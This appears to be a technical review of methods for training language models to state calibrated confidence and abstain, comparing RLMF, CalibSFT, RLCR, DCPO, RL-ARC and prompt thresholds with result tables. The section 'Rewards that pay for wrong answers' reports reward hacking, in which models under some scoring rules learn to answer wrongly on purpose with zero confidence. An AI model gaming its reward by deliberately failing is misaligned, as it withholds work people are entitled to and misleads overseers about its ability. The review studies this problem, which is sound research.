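RLMF's RL stage trained on one dataset, but the warm-up before it used 200 questions from each of the ten test tasks. Liu and colleagues' claim that RLMF generalizes to ten tasks after training on one dataset is therefore true only of the RL stage. For each warm-up question, the model gave one response to train on and 20 more to estimate its intrinsic confidence, and those estimates became the targets. This taught the model what faithful confidences look like on every kind of question in the test, whereas Faithful Uncertainty Tuning trained only on PopQA.

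The warm-up alone raised Llama's average from 0.60 to 0.72, above both the prompt and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The results are not fully comparable, because the warmed-up model expresses confidence in numbers and the other two methods use hedges. Qwen benefited less directly. After the warm-up alone, it scored only 0.35 on SciQ and 0.25 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

RLMF without the warm-up is a better test of generalization. Llama still scored about 0.8, but Qwen's average fell from 0.83 to about 0.69, barely above the 0.67 from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The strong results on unfamiliar tasks therefore depend partly on the warm-up, at least for Qwen. The researchers chose each model's checkpoint (a saved stage of training) by its score on the PopQA test questions, so the PopQA results are somewhat optimistic.

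### A revised faithfulness metric

These scores use cMFG\*, which Liu and colleagues introduced to correct a fault in cMFG, the measure from the MetaFaith study. If a model's confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1, six of cMFG's ten confidence bands are empty. Each empty band gets a default score of 0.5, so even a perfectly faithful model scores only 0.70. cMFG\* instead divides the answers into groups of equal size and weights each group by the range of confidence it covers, so only the range the model uses affects the score.

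The change did not create RLMF's lead. Liu and colleagues also report the old scores:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: cMFG / cMFG\* | Qwen3-8B: cMFG / cMFG\* |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.58 / 0.67 |
| RLMF, hedges | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.83 |

On Llama, RLMF beats the better of the prompt and SFT by 0.15 on both metrics. On Qwen, its lead is 0.25 on the old metric and 0.16 on the new one. The weaker methods change order on Llama, where SFT beats the prompt by 0.05 on the old metric but trails it by 0.01 on the new one. On Qwen, the prompt beats the untrained model only on the new metric.

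The old cMFG scores are also better evidence than the cMFG\* scores that RLMF's hedges follow the model's confidence. A model that attaches the same hedge to every answer can score at most about 0.75 on cMFG, so a score of 0.83 or 0.84 requires hedges that express more confidence, at least to some extent, when the model is more confident. On cMFG\*, a model can score well with a constant hedge if its confidence has a narrow range. For example, if its confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, writing "80%" after every sentence would score 0.90.

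RLMF has another advantage because it trains on almost the same quantity that the test measures. Both estimate intrinsic confidence by having Qwen3-32B check whether sampled responses support each sentence. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning treats any answer that does not contradict the first as agreeing with it, while the test gives only half credit when a response neither supports nor contradicts a sentence.

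### The prompt behind the baselines

The appendix leaves some doubt about the comparison with prompting. It lists the original models among those that received the MetaFaith prompt, which tells the model that it has "high metacognitive sensitivity" and should hedge precisely when uncertain. If that list is right, the untrained row and the MetaFaith row used the same instruction.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two rows. Each average covers about 10,000 answers, so random variation in accuracy should be well under two points, yet Qwen's accuracy was 55% in one row and 51% in the other. The most likely explanation is that the untrained models had a different prompt and the appendix describes it wrongly. Until this is clear, the drop in accuracy of three or four points is only tentative evidence against prompting.

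The prompt also omits the list of hedges with probabilities that worked best in Liu and colleagues' 2025 study of MetaFaith, so the comparison probably understates what a prompt can achieve.

Prompt wording also affected RL. In early runs without the warm-up or the multiplier, the researchers trained Llama with six different system prompts. The average was 0.63 with a simple prompt that described confidence as the chance of being correct, and 0.72 with a prompt that described self-awareness and explained the confidence scale. The 0.09 difference is larger than the untrained Llama's gain from the MetaFaith prompt, so a poor prompt can reduce the benefit of training.

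### Accuracy and factual calibration

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning reduced Qwen's accuracy far more than its developers, Eikema and colleagues, had found with OLMo 2. They tested it only on factual questions like those in its training set, while the ten tasks include mathematics and reading comprehension. Training on short trivia answers may have made Qwen less likely to work through problems, although Llama's average accuracy did not change.

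RLMF raised Llama's accuracy from 31% to 41%. The warm-up alone left it at 30%, so the gain came from the RL stage, which rewards correct answers as well as faithful confidence. These accuracy figures depend on the test conditions, because the small models answered without a thinking mode and in at most 256 tokens, which left little room for long solutions.

The Brier scores compare the model's *intrinsic* confidence, estimated from repeated samples, with the facts, so they don't measure the accuracy of the confidence it states. RLMF improved the score from 0.31 to 0.19 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.26 for Llama, but ordinary RL did better for Llama, at 0.20.

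Llama's 0.26 is worse than the 0.24 that a model with 41% accuracy could score by stating 41% confidence in every answer. Even if Llama's hedges matched its intrinsic confidence perfectly, they would predict its errors no better than the same warning on every answer. RLMF taught Llama to report how consistent its answers were, but that consistency only weakly predicted whether they were correct.

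### Hedges written by a second model

RLMF prompts Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to rewrite the original response, using a selection of suitable hedges for each sentence and a description of the intended style. Developers can therefore change the tone for different readers without repeating the training, but every response needs a second model call. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning doesn't need this call because its model writes the hedges itself.

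Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite also rates how decisive the rewritten sentences sound. A model that grades its own hedges may agree with them more than a human reader would. Liu and colleagues report that they repeated the MetaFaith checks against human ratings, but *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* found that this model's reliability depends on how many answers it scores at once. Its ratings of 300 short hedged answers had a correlation of 0.44 with human readings when it scored them one at a time and 0.83 in batches of 20. The larger Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 0.87 and 0.88. This problem cannot explain most of RLMF's lead, since the numbers score 0.84 and 0.83 without any judge of the wording.

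Human raters strongly preferred RLMF's hedged text to that of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, choosing it in 98% of comparisons for variety, 98% for naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suitability to the context. The raters agreed closely with one another. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning is easy to beat on these criteria because it repeats a small set of phrases, especially in longer answers. The raters did not compare RLMF with a prompted model, which generates its own wording.

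The result is stronger evidence about the rewriting than about RL. The same rewriting prompt could turn any sentence-level confidence estimate into varied hedges, including an estimate from repeated sampling. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a related approach that adjusts the wording after the model has answered, and reports better results than prompting alone. The quality of that approach depends on the confidence estimate it receives, and the most robust estimate in the paper's tests came from repeated sampling, which takes a lot of compute. RL mainly contributes a usable estimate in a single response.

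That saving requires more work in advance. Each RLMF run used six GPUs, because it has to sample and check 32 responses per question throughout training. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning needed 15 hours to prepare its data and about 2.5 hours to train each model on a single H100.

### Hedges in long reasoning

Liu and colleagues turned thinking off, or set it to the minimum where they could not turn it off, so their results do not cover the long reasoning that many current systems write before answering. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* tests hedges within such reasoning. It uses open models from 2025 or earlier, including QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

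The small DeepSeek model got 6% of the questions right on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, but its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.68. Two MetaFaith-style prompts, including the version with the hedge list, raised accuracy but barely changed average faithfulness, whether the researchers estimated intrinsic confidence from token probabilities, the model's internal activations or repeated sampling.

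Training to reason can also change how a model hedges without changing its confidence. The researchers compared two chat models with versions fine-tuned on about two million reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on graduate-level science questions, with confidence estimated from internal activations:

| Model | Decisiveness: before → after | Intrinsic confidence: before → after | cMFG\*: before → after |
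|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.64 |

The fine-tuned models wrote many more expressions of doubt and self-correction, but they were no less confident by this measure. They apparently learned the style of careful reasoning from their training examples without learning when doubt was warranted. The high scores before fine-tuning are less impressive than they look, because a model that always sounds certain does well on cMFG\* if its confidence is always high.

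Across reasoning traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence from token probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence from repeated sampling. RLMF uses repeated sampling to measure confidence in both training and testing, so its scores do not show whether a model's hedges would also match its token probabilities.

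## Why trained confidence clusters at high values and how rewards are gamed

Models rarely state low confidence before RL, which gives RL few chances to reinforce it. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B answer each problem in a large mathematics set ten times. For all three models, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. Most wrong answers also came with one of a few high values.

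### Why rare values change slowly

After it has written an answer, a model in effect picks its confidence from a list. In a simplified version of RL, the average update to the model's preference for each value is:

Update = probability of writing the value × (average reward for the value − average reward over all values)

Because of the first factor, a value that the model almost never writes gains very little from an update, however much better it is. Wang and colleagues derive from this that if a model writes one value with probability 1 − ε, the sizes of all the updates under a Brier reward add up to at most 2ε. For a model that states one value 98% of the time, ε is 0.02 and the limit is 0.04.

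In an invented example, a model states 95% confidence in 98% of cases and 40% in the rest, on questions that it gets right 40% of the time. The average Brier penalty is 0.54 for stating 95% and 0.24 for stating 40%. But the update toward 40% is only about 0.006, which is how often the model states it (0.02) times how far its penalty falls below the model's average (0.296). If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the update would be about 0.076, or 13 times as large. About 85% of groups of eight responses would not contain the 40% answer at all.

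The limit slows change but does not rule it out. Rewarding Doubt taught Llama 3 8B to use low confidence scores as well as high ones on trivia questions in a week-long run. Wang and colleagues' RL runs lasted 160 steps, and the clustering persisted throughout.

### Confidence that barely follows difficulty

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two other RL methods, ECE improved from 0.238–0.258 to 0.078–0.142, but AUROC worsened from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680. The eight responses to each question contained fewer than 5.3 different confidence values on average. The models had mostly brought their average confidence closer to their accuracy by shifting between a few frequently used values.

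The finished RLCR model looks better on benchmarks. Its average AUROC over eight mathematics sets was 0.824, compared with 0.719 before training. Benchmarks may give better results because they include very easy and very hard questions, which are simpler to tell apart, while RLCR's training kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

The gain was also uneven across datasets. RLCR's accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath (51.8%) than on the easier MATH-500 (90.8%), but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower, at about 75%. The model was therefore somewhat underconfident on MATH-500 and overconfident by 23 points on MinervaMath, where training had hardly changed its AUROC (0.608 before, 0.616 after).

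### How CalibSFT widens the range before RL

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a short round of supervised fine-tuning that spreads a model's confidence over the whole scale before RL begins. The model first answers each training question 50 times. Each response then gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result:

Target = 0.5 × success rate + 0.5 × result (1 if right, 0 if wrong)

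If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the success rate is 0.6. The target is 0.8 for each right response and 0.3 for each wrong one. The average target over all 50 is (30 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.3) ÷ 50 = 0.6, which still matches the model's accuracy on the question. Using the success rate alone would give every response the same target of 0.6, which wouldn't help the model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

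Many questions are so easy or so hard that all 50 responses get the same result, and 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. To keep these extreme targets from dominating, the researchers drew 349 responses for each of 100 target values. The model learns to reproduce the reasoning and answer from correct responses, but only the confidence from wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues prove that these targets preserve the best confidence for each question under any proper scoring rule. But the fine-tuning uses the ordinary SFT loss, so a model that can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones would learn to alternate between "80%" and "30%" instead of always writing "60%". The equal sampling changes the proportions further. CalibSFT is therefore better seen as a starting point that RL can correct than as a complete calibration method.

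Tests of the separate parts give mixed support for the design. Equal sampling reduced the share of responses taken up by three confidence values from 92% to 47%, but it also slightly lowered AUROC, from 0.817 to 0.799. These tests stopped before RL, so they do not show directly that the wider spread is what helps later. Adding wrong reasoning to the training data left accuracy unchanged from CalibSFT at 58.5% but raised ECE from 0.142 to 0.169.

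### Five RL methods with and without CalibSFT

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with five RL methods, starting either from the usual model or from a version fine-tuned with CalibSFT. The methods were RLCR, Rewarding Doubt, CoCA, DCPO and C3RL. In CoCA, the model states its confidence before answering. DCPO separates the training signals for answers and confidence, while C3RL uses a scale from 0 to 9 and compares confidence with a reference accuracy. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC, averaged over eight benchmarks.

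| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% / 0.344 / 0.719 | 45.4% / 0.469 / 0.657 |
| RLVR | 64.2% / 0.315 / 0.732 | 43.9% / 0.515 / 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% / 0.142 / 0.799 | 46.4% / 0.255 / 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% / 0.145 / 0.824 | 44.0% / 0.312 / 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% / 0.086 / 0.863 | 45.7% / 0.182 / 0.713 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% / 0.169 / 0.811 | 43.7% / 0.240 / 0.699 |
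| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 67.6% / 0.143 / 0.870 | 45.6% / 0.189 / 0.739 |
| CoCA | 63.6% / 0.200 / 0.807 | 43.7% / 0.241 / 0.668 |
| CalibSFT, then CoCA | 65.1% / 0.185 / 0.856 | 45.6% / 0.189 / 0.712 |
| DCPO | 64.7% / 0.122 / 0.782 | 44.0% / 0.324 / 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% / 0.104 / 0.851 | 44.8% / 0.173 / 0.728 |
| C3RL | 65.6% / 0.281 / 0.684 | 43.4% / 0.480 / 0.622 |
| CalibSFT, then C3RL | 66.2% / 0.144 / 0.797 | 44.6% / 0.174 / 0.630 |

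CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for every method, in mathematics and in other subjects. Neither CalibSFT nor RL was enough alone. In other subjects, CalibSFT without RL lowered ECE but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model was less overconfident but worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. Adding RL raised AUROC above 0.657 for four of the five methods.

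CalibSFT also made the confidence values more varied. RLCR's three most common values made up 68% of its responses in mathematics, but 21% when CalibSFT came first. More varied confidence can raise ECE where the clustered values happened to be close to the model's accuracy. On DROP, a reading comprehension set, DCPO had an ECE of only 0.023 because its confidence clustered near its accuracy of 83%. With CalibSFT, its ECE rose to 0.136, but its AUROC also rose from 0.593 to 0.759.

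Adding CalibSFT raised average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 points elsewhere. About nine tenths of the gain outside mathematics came from LiveBench's reasoning questions. The untrained model answered 52.9% of these correctly. Models trained with the five RL methods alone scored between 26% and 33%, and those that also had CalibSFT scored between 38% and 45%. CalibSFT therefore recovered some of the accuracy lost in training on mathematics but did not improve accuracy in general.

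Wang and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold above which they could guarantee, with 95% statistical confidence, that no more than 20% of answers were wrong. On subjects other than mathematics, none of the five original methods had such a threshold. With CalibSFT's better ranking, the models could answer between 17% and 23% of the questions under this guarantee. A model with the same accuracy and a perfect ranking could have answered about 55%.

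The fine-tuning took 8.8 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for a 200-step RLCR run. But generating the 50 responses per question took another 147, so CalibSFT more than doubles the total compute unless a developer reuses the responses for several runs. Generating ten per question instead would take about 32 GPU-hours.

A developer could also try to widen the range with a prompt. Asking a model to divide its confidence among several answers produces lower numbers even before training, which may be one reason that format worked well with RLCR's reward. Wang and colleagues did not compare CalibSFT with such a prompt.

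### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Training can also reward low confidence too much. In Damani and colleagues' guessing game, a model trained with a badly chosen reward learned to fail on purpose and report zero confidence. Tan and colleagues showed that this also happens on ordinary datasets.

Under their test, a proper scoring rule is safe if a right answer at near-zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR's reward just passes, because both earn 0. If the Brier penalty counts double, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − 2 = −1, while a wrong one earns 0. An honest attempt with a chance p of success earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns more.

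The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with different rewards. DeepMath is a set of mathematics problems. In one version of HotpotQA, the researchers removed two of the source texts at random, so some questions lacked the information needed to answer them.

| Reward | Failing pays if the chance of success is below | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with texts removed, easy / hard | Full HotpotQA |
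|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 53.1% | 62.7% / 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Logarithmic rule only | 100% | 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% |
| Brier rule only | 100% | 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + logarithmic rule | 65% | 0% | 20.2% / 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness + double Brier rule | 50% | 0% | 53.0% / 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic rule | About 1% | 53.3% | 62.7% / 20.9% | 65.4% |
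| Correctness + Brier rule (RLCR) | Never | 51.1% | 63.2% / 20.3% | 65.0% |

With only a scoring rule as the reward, the model stopped giving right answers. The two weaker combinations had more selective effects. On HotpotQA with texts removed, the double Brier rule cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up mainly on questions it was unlikely to get right. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On full HotpotQA, where the model could usually find the answer, accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on that version would have missed the problem.

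Reducing the weight of the logarithmic rule to 0.19 prevented visible gaming. But even rewards that pass the test can lower accuracy for other reasons. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic rules gives no incentive to fail, but the model trained with it reached only 33.1% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems. Tan and colleagues also designed safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The trained models' errors mostly shifted in the intended direction, so a developer can choose which kind of error to risk.

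Giving up is easier to learn than calibration, so these results need not conflict with the finding that RL rarely discovers low confidence. The model earns a good reward on every hard question by repeating the same answer and the same confidence value, so it does not need to judge each answer separately. The logarithmic rule also pushes the model harder towards low values because it penalizes confident errors heavily.

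### Separate signals for answers and confidence: DCPO

A reward that cannot be gamed may still slow a model's learning to answer correctly. RLCR gives one reward for the whole response, so the reasoning behind a right answer earns less credit when the confidence is badly chosen. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen et al., 2026) argues that the goals of accuracy and calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. The paper proves this for a model whose confidence is a fixed property of each response and tends to be higher for right answers. Such a model can lower its average confidence only by producing more of its less confident responses, which are also more often wrong. The argument applies less clearly to stated confidence, because a model can change the number without changing the answer.

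The DCPO method gives each response two rewards. The correctness reward affects only the updates for the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward affects only the updates for the confidence. DCPO trains the answers and the confidence in the same run, while Rewarding Doubt does not train the answers. These results are for Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode, averaged over five mathematics sets and three programming sets.

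| Training | Mathematics: accuracy / ECE | Programming: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 57.4% / 0.372 | 51.4% / 0.287 |
| RLCR | 56.5% / 0.139 | 48.2% / 0.186 |
| DCPO | 60.8% / 0.128 | 51.5% / 0.175 |

By these figures, DCPO does not reduce accuracy. It also matched the 60.4% that the RLVR model scored in mathematics when it did not have to state a confidence. The untrained model was less accurate when it had to state a confidence (46.4% against 49.0%), which suggests that the request itself can lower accuracy by a few points. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, its accuracy in mathematics fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

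Wang and colleagues tested the same model with a different training set-up and did not confirm DCPO's advantage over RLCR. RLCR was slightly more accurate in mathematics (65.3% against 64.7%) and had a higher AUROC. RLCR's loss of accuracy may therefore depend more on how developers train it than on any unavoidable conflict.

DCPO's confidence reward can favour overconfidence when a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Like CalibSFT's, its target mixes the group's success rate with the response's own result, but its penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target. With equal weights and a success rate of 60%, the targets are again 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Such a model would receive an average penalty of 0.24 for stating its actual success rate of 60%, but only 0.20 for stating 80%.

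### A second confidence for the reasoning: RL-ARC

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep RLCR's combined reward but ask the model for separate confidence scores for its reasoning and its answer. If the answer is right, the reward falls as the squared difference between the two scores grows. If the answer is wrong, the reward falls as the square of the reasoning score grows. Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested each on six mathematics datasets and six others. Each table cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

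| Model and training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR | 56.9% / 0.40 / 0.45 | 47.6% / 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% / 0.22 / 0.58 | 46.0% / 0.20 / 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% / 0.18 / 0.60 | 47.3% / 0.16 / 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLVR | 66.6% / 0.32 / 0.66 | 47.2% / 0.48 / 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% / 0.16 / 0.76 | 51.0% / 0.22 / 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% / 0.15 / 0.83 | 51.6% / 0.17 / 0.69 |
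| R1-distilled Llama 8B, RLVR | 59.5% / 0.35 / 0.51 | 40.5% / 0.53 / 0.52 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, RLCR | 52.1% / 0.29 / 0.80 | 42.1% / 0.28 / 0.64 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% / 0.25 / 0.81 | 43.3% / 0.19 / 0.64 |

Compared with RLVR, RL-ARC lowered the two Qwen models' accuracy in mathematics by at most half a percentage point. It lowered Llama's by 2.8 points, and RLCR lowered Llama's by 7.4. On other subjects, Llama was more accurate after RL-ARC than after RLVR but still below the untrained model's 46.0%.

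On other subjects, the improvement in calibration over RLCR was mostly in ECE, while AUROC stayed the same for two of the three models. This is likely because the extra terms make the reward improper. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and both extra penalties have a weight of 0.5 (invented values), the model maximizes its expected reward by stating about 54% confidence in the answer and 32% in the reasoning. The reward therefore pushes stated confidence below the true chance, which reduces ECE in a model that would otherwise be overconfident.

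Lee and Lee also tested the two penalties separately on Qwen2.5-7B. On subjects other than mathematics, the penalty for wrong answers lowered ECE from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.15 and AUROC from 0.54 to 0.53. The penalty for right answers gave an ECE of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.55. So for this model, nearly all the gain in calibration came from lowering confidence overall, which rescaling could also do.

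## Answer only if you are sure enough: confidence thresholds in the prompt

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, the reader has to decide whether the answer is safe to use. A developer can instead tell the model how sure it must be to answer, and let it reply "I don't know" when it is less sure than that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding such thresholds to ordinary benchmarks because most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. A model tuned to score well on such a test should therefore never abstain. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked use this kind of grading.

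Their instruction tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. It also states the scoring: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, the loss is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which contradicts its own formula.) An answer with a chance p of being right then earns this on average:

Expected score = p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

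This is above zero only when p is above 75%. The same calculation works for other thresholds:

| Chance of being right | Average score at t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | At t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | At t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Many earlier tests penalized wrong answers without telling the model. One exception is *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), whose prompt lists the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. Kalai and colleagues argue that hidden penalties make the ranking of models arbitrary, since a mild penalty favors models that guess more and a harsh one favors models that refuse more. When the prompt states the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. They call this ability *behavioral calibration*. Testers can check it by counting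 right and wrong answers at each threshold, without asking the model for a confidence number. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models have it.

### Whether untrained models follow the threshold

GPT-4o follows a stated threshold loosely. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave it 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The prompt told it to estimate its chance of being right, without writing the estimate down, and to abstain by asking for help if the estimate was below a threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose from 0 to 100%, but it was too cautious. According to a statistical model fitted to its choices, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46% when its internal confidence was 80%.

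The same prompt barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, the model abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the most effective paraphrase in their main experiment, so Gemma's results there show the effect of a carefully chosen prompt.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found that the threshold barely changed how often Qwen3-14B answered. It answered 78% of 200 TriviaQA questions at a threshold of 60% and 75% at a threshold of 95%. At the higher threshold, 43% of its answers were wrong. GPT-4o may have done better because it is a stronger model, because it had options to choose from, or because it was prompted to estimate its confidence first. Neither prompt included a penalty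 for wrong answers, so these experiments tested only part of Kalai and colleagues' instruction.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention without a threshold, on questions that have no definite answer as asked. In one example, the model is asked how much of a drug to give a dog and is told the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they came from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

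A system prompt that described when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more, without many more needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt can fix the underlying weakness, but they did not compare it with training designed to teach abstention. They did track abstention through the ordinary training of one model family, Tülu 3. Training on examples and human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context, and the RLVR stage then made it worse. An 8-billion-parameter model judged which responses counted as abstentions and was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, so small differences in these results are unreliable.

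### Training with the threshold in the prompt

Training a model to follow the threshold has proved difficult. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with Kalai and colleagues' instruction, a random threshold and the matching penalty. After up to 60 training steps, the model refused more often, but its refusals hardly depended on the threshold. It even refused at a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

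Terven and colleagues had a similar result with Qwen3-14B. Their reward was 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is Kalai and colleagues' scoring multiplied by 1 − t. They trained four versions on 504 trivia questions and compared them with two methods that leave the answering model unchanged:

- A confidence filter uses the untrained model's internal probability that its answer is true. The researchers rescale this probability using 500 graded answers, and the software withholds any answer that falls below the threshold.
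- A trained judge, much like Kapoor and colleagues', does the same with a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 graded answers.

The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. Each cell gives the share of questions answered, the share of those answers that were wrong, and the average score.

| Method (Qwen3-14B) | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% / 42.9% / −0.14 | 57.1% / 74.1% / −0.28 |
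| RL, best of four versions | 27.6% / 22.1% / 0.01 | 10.0% / 48.5% / −0.02 |
| Confidence filter | 20.2% / 23.0% / 0.02 | 10.7% / 63.6% / −0.03 |
| Trained judge | 30.9% / 14.5% / 0.04 | 9.5% / 43.0% / −0.01 |
| Never answering | 0% / none / 0 | 0% / none / 0 |

RL improved greatly on the prompt, but mainly by making the model more cautious at every threshold. On the 200-question panel, the best RL version answered 29.8% of questions at a threshold of 60% and 24.5% at 95%. At the 95% threshold, about a quarter of its answers were still wrong. A version trained on the same prompts but with a fixed penalty reacted to the threshold about as much. The differences between the four RL versions varied from one training run to the next, so their ranking is uncertain.

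Terven and colleagues point out one possible reason. If every response in an RL group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount, so the comparison between them doesn't change. The threshold therefore affects learning directly only when a group contains both answers and abstentions. Wu and colleagues' first attempt also compared responses within groups, so it may have had the same problem.

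Without any change to the weights, the filter scored about as well as the best RL version. The trained judge did better than both on TriviaQA. Each judge took about 0.6 hours to train, compared with about 2 hours for each RL run. With the filter and the judge, software applies the threshold, so the model doesn't have to interpret it.

None of the methods did better than never answering on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. The trained judge was much better than the filter at telling right answers from wrong ones there (AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648). But the researchers had fitted its probabilities to TriviaQA, and too many of the answers it let through were wrong. Automatic grading somewhat overstates all these error rates. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that the grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting them hardly changed the judge's lead on TriviaQA.

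### Applying the threshold after the answer

Wu and colleagues solved their problem by taking the threshold out of the prompt. The model always writes an answer and a confidence p, and the software replaces the answer with "I don't know" if p is below the user's threshold. The reward covers all thresholds at once. With 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, only thresholds below p count, because the software withholds the answer at the others. Adding up the rewards over those thresholds gives:

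Right answer: ∫₀ᵖ (1 − t) dt = p − p²/2

Wrong answer: ∫₀ᵖ (−t) dt = −p²/2

Doubling both gives the training reward:

Right answer: 2p − p² = 1 − (1 − p)²

Wrong answer: −p²

This is the correctness-plus-Brier reward that RLCR uses. It is proportional to the average score the model would earn if users' thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

If more users have thresholds near 0% or 100%, the same method gives a logarithmic reward. Wu and colleagues scale it so that right and wrong answers both earn 0 at the lowest allowed confidence. A model therefore gains nothing by failing on purpose, whereas it could gain from this when Damani and colleagues added a plain logarithmic penalty to the correctness reward.

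Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on mathematics problems and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, and on SimpleQA's factual questions. Each table cell gives accuracy, a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE) that does not use bins, and AUROC.

| Training | BeyondAIME | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% / 0.632 / 0.715 | 6.2% / 0.821 / 0.561 |
| RLVR | 36.1% / 0.560 / 0.786 | not reported |
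| Correctness + Brier rule | 39.5% / 0.177 / 0.902 | 5.8% / 0.459 / 0.704 |
| Scaled logarithmic rule | 36.4% / 0.174 / 0.854 | not reported |

On mathematics, training greatly improved both calibration and the ranking of answers, with no sign of lower accuracy. The Brier version was slightly more accurate than RLVR on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions (75.5% against 70.5%, and 62.1% against 60.8%), but these tests have too few problems for such differences to mean much.

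The gains carried over only partly to factual questions. The trained model got 5.8% of SimpleQA right and had a calibration error of 0.459, so its average confidence was around 50%. With a threshold of 50%, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54.0% of questions, up from 14.2% before training. Always abstaining would have been correct on 94.2%. The trained model must still have answered at least 40% of questions wrongly.

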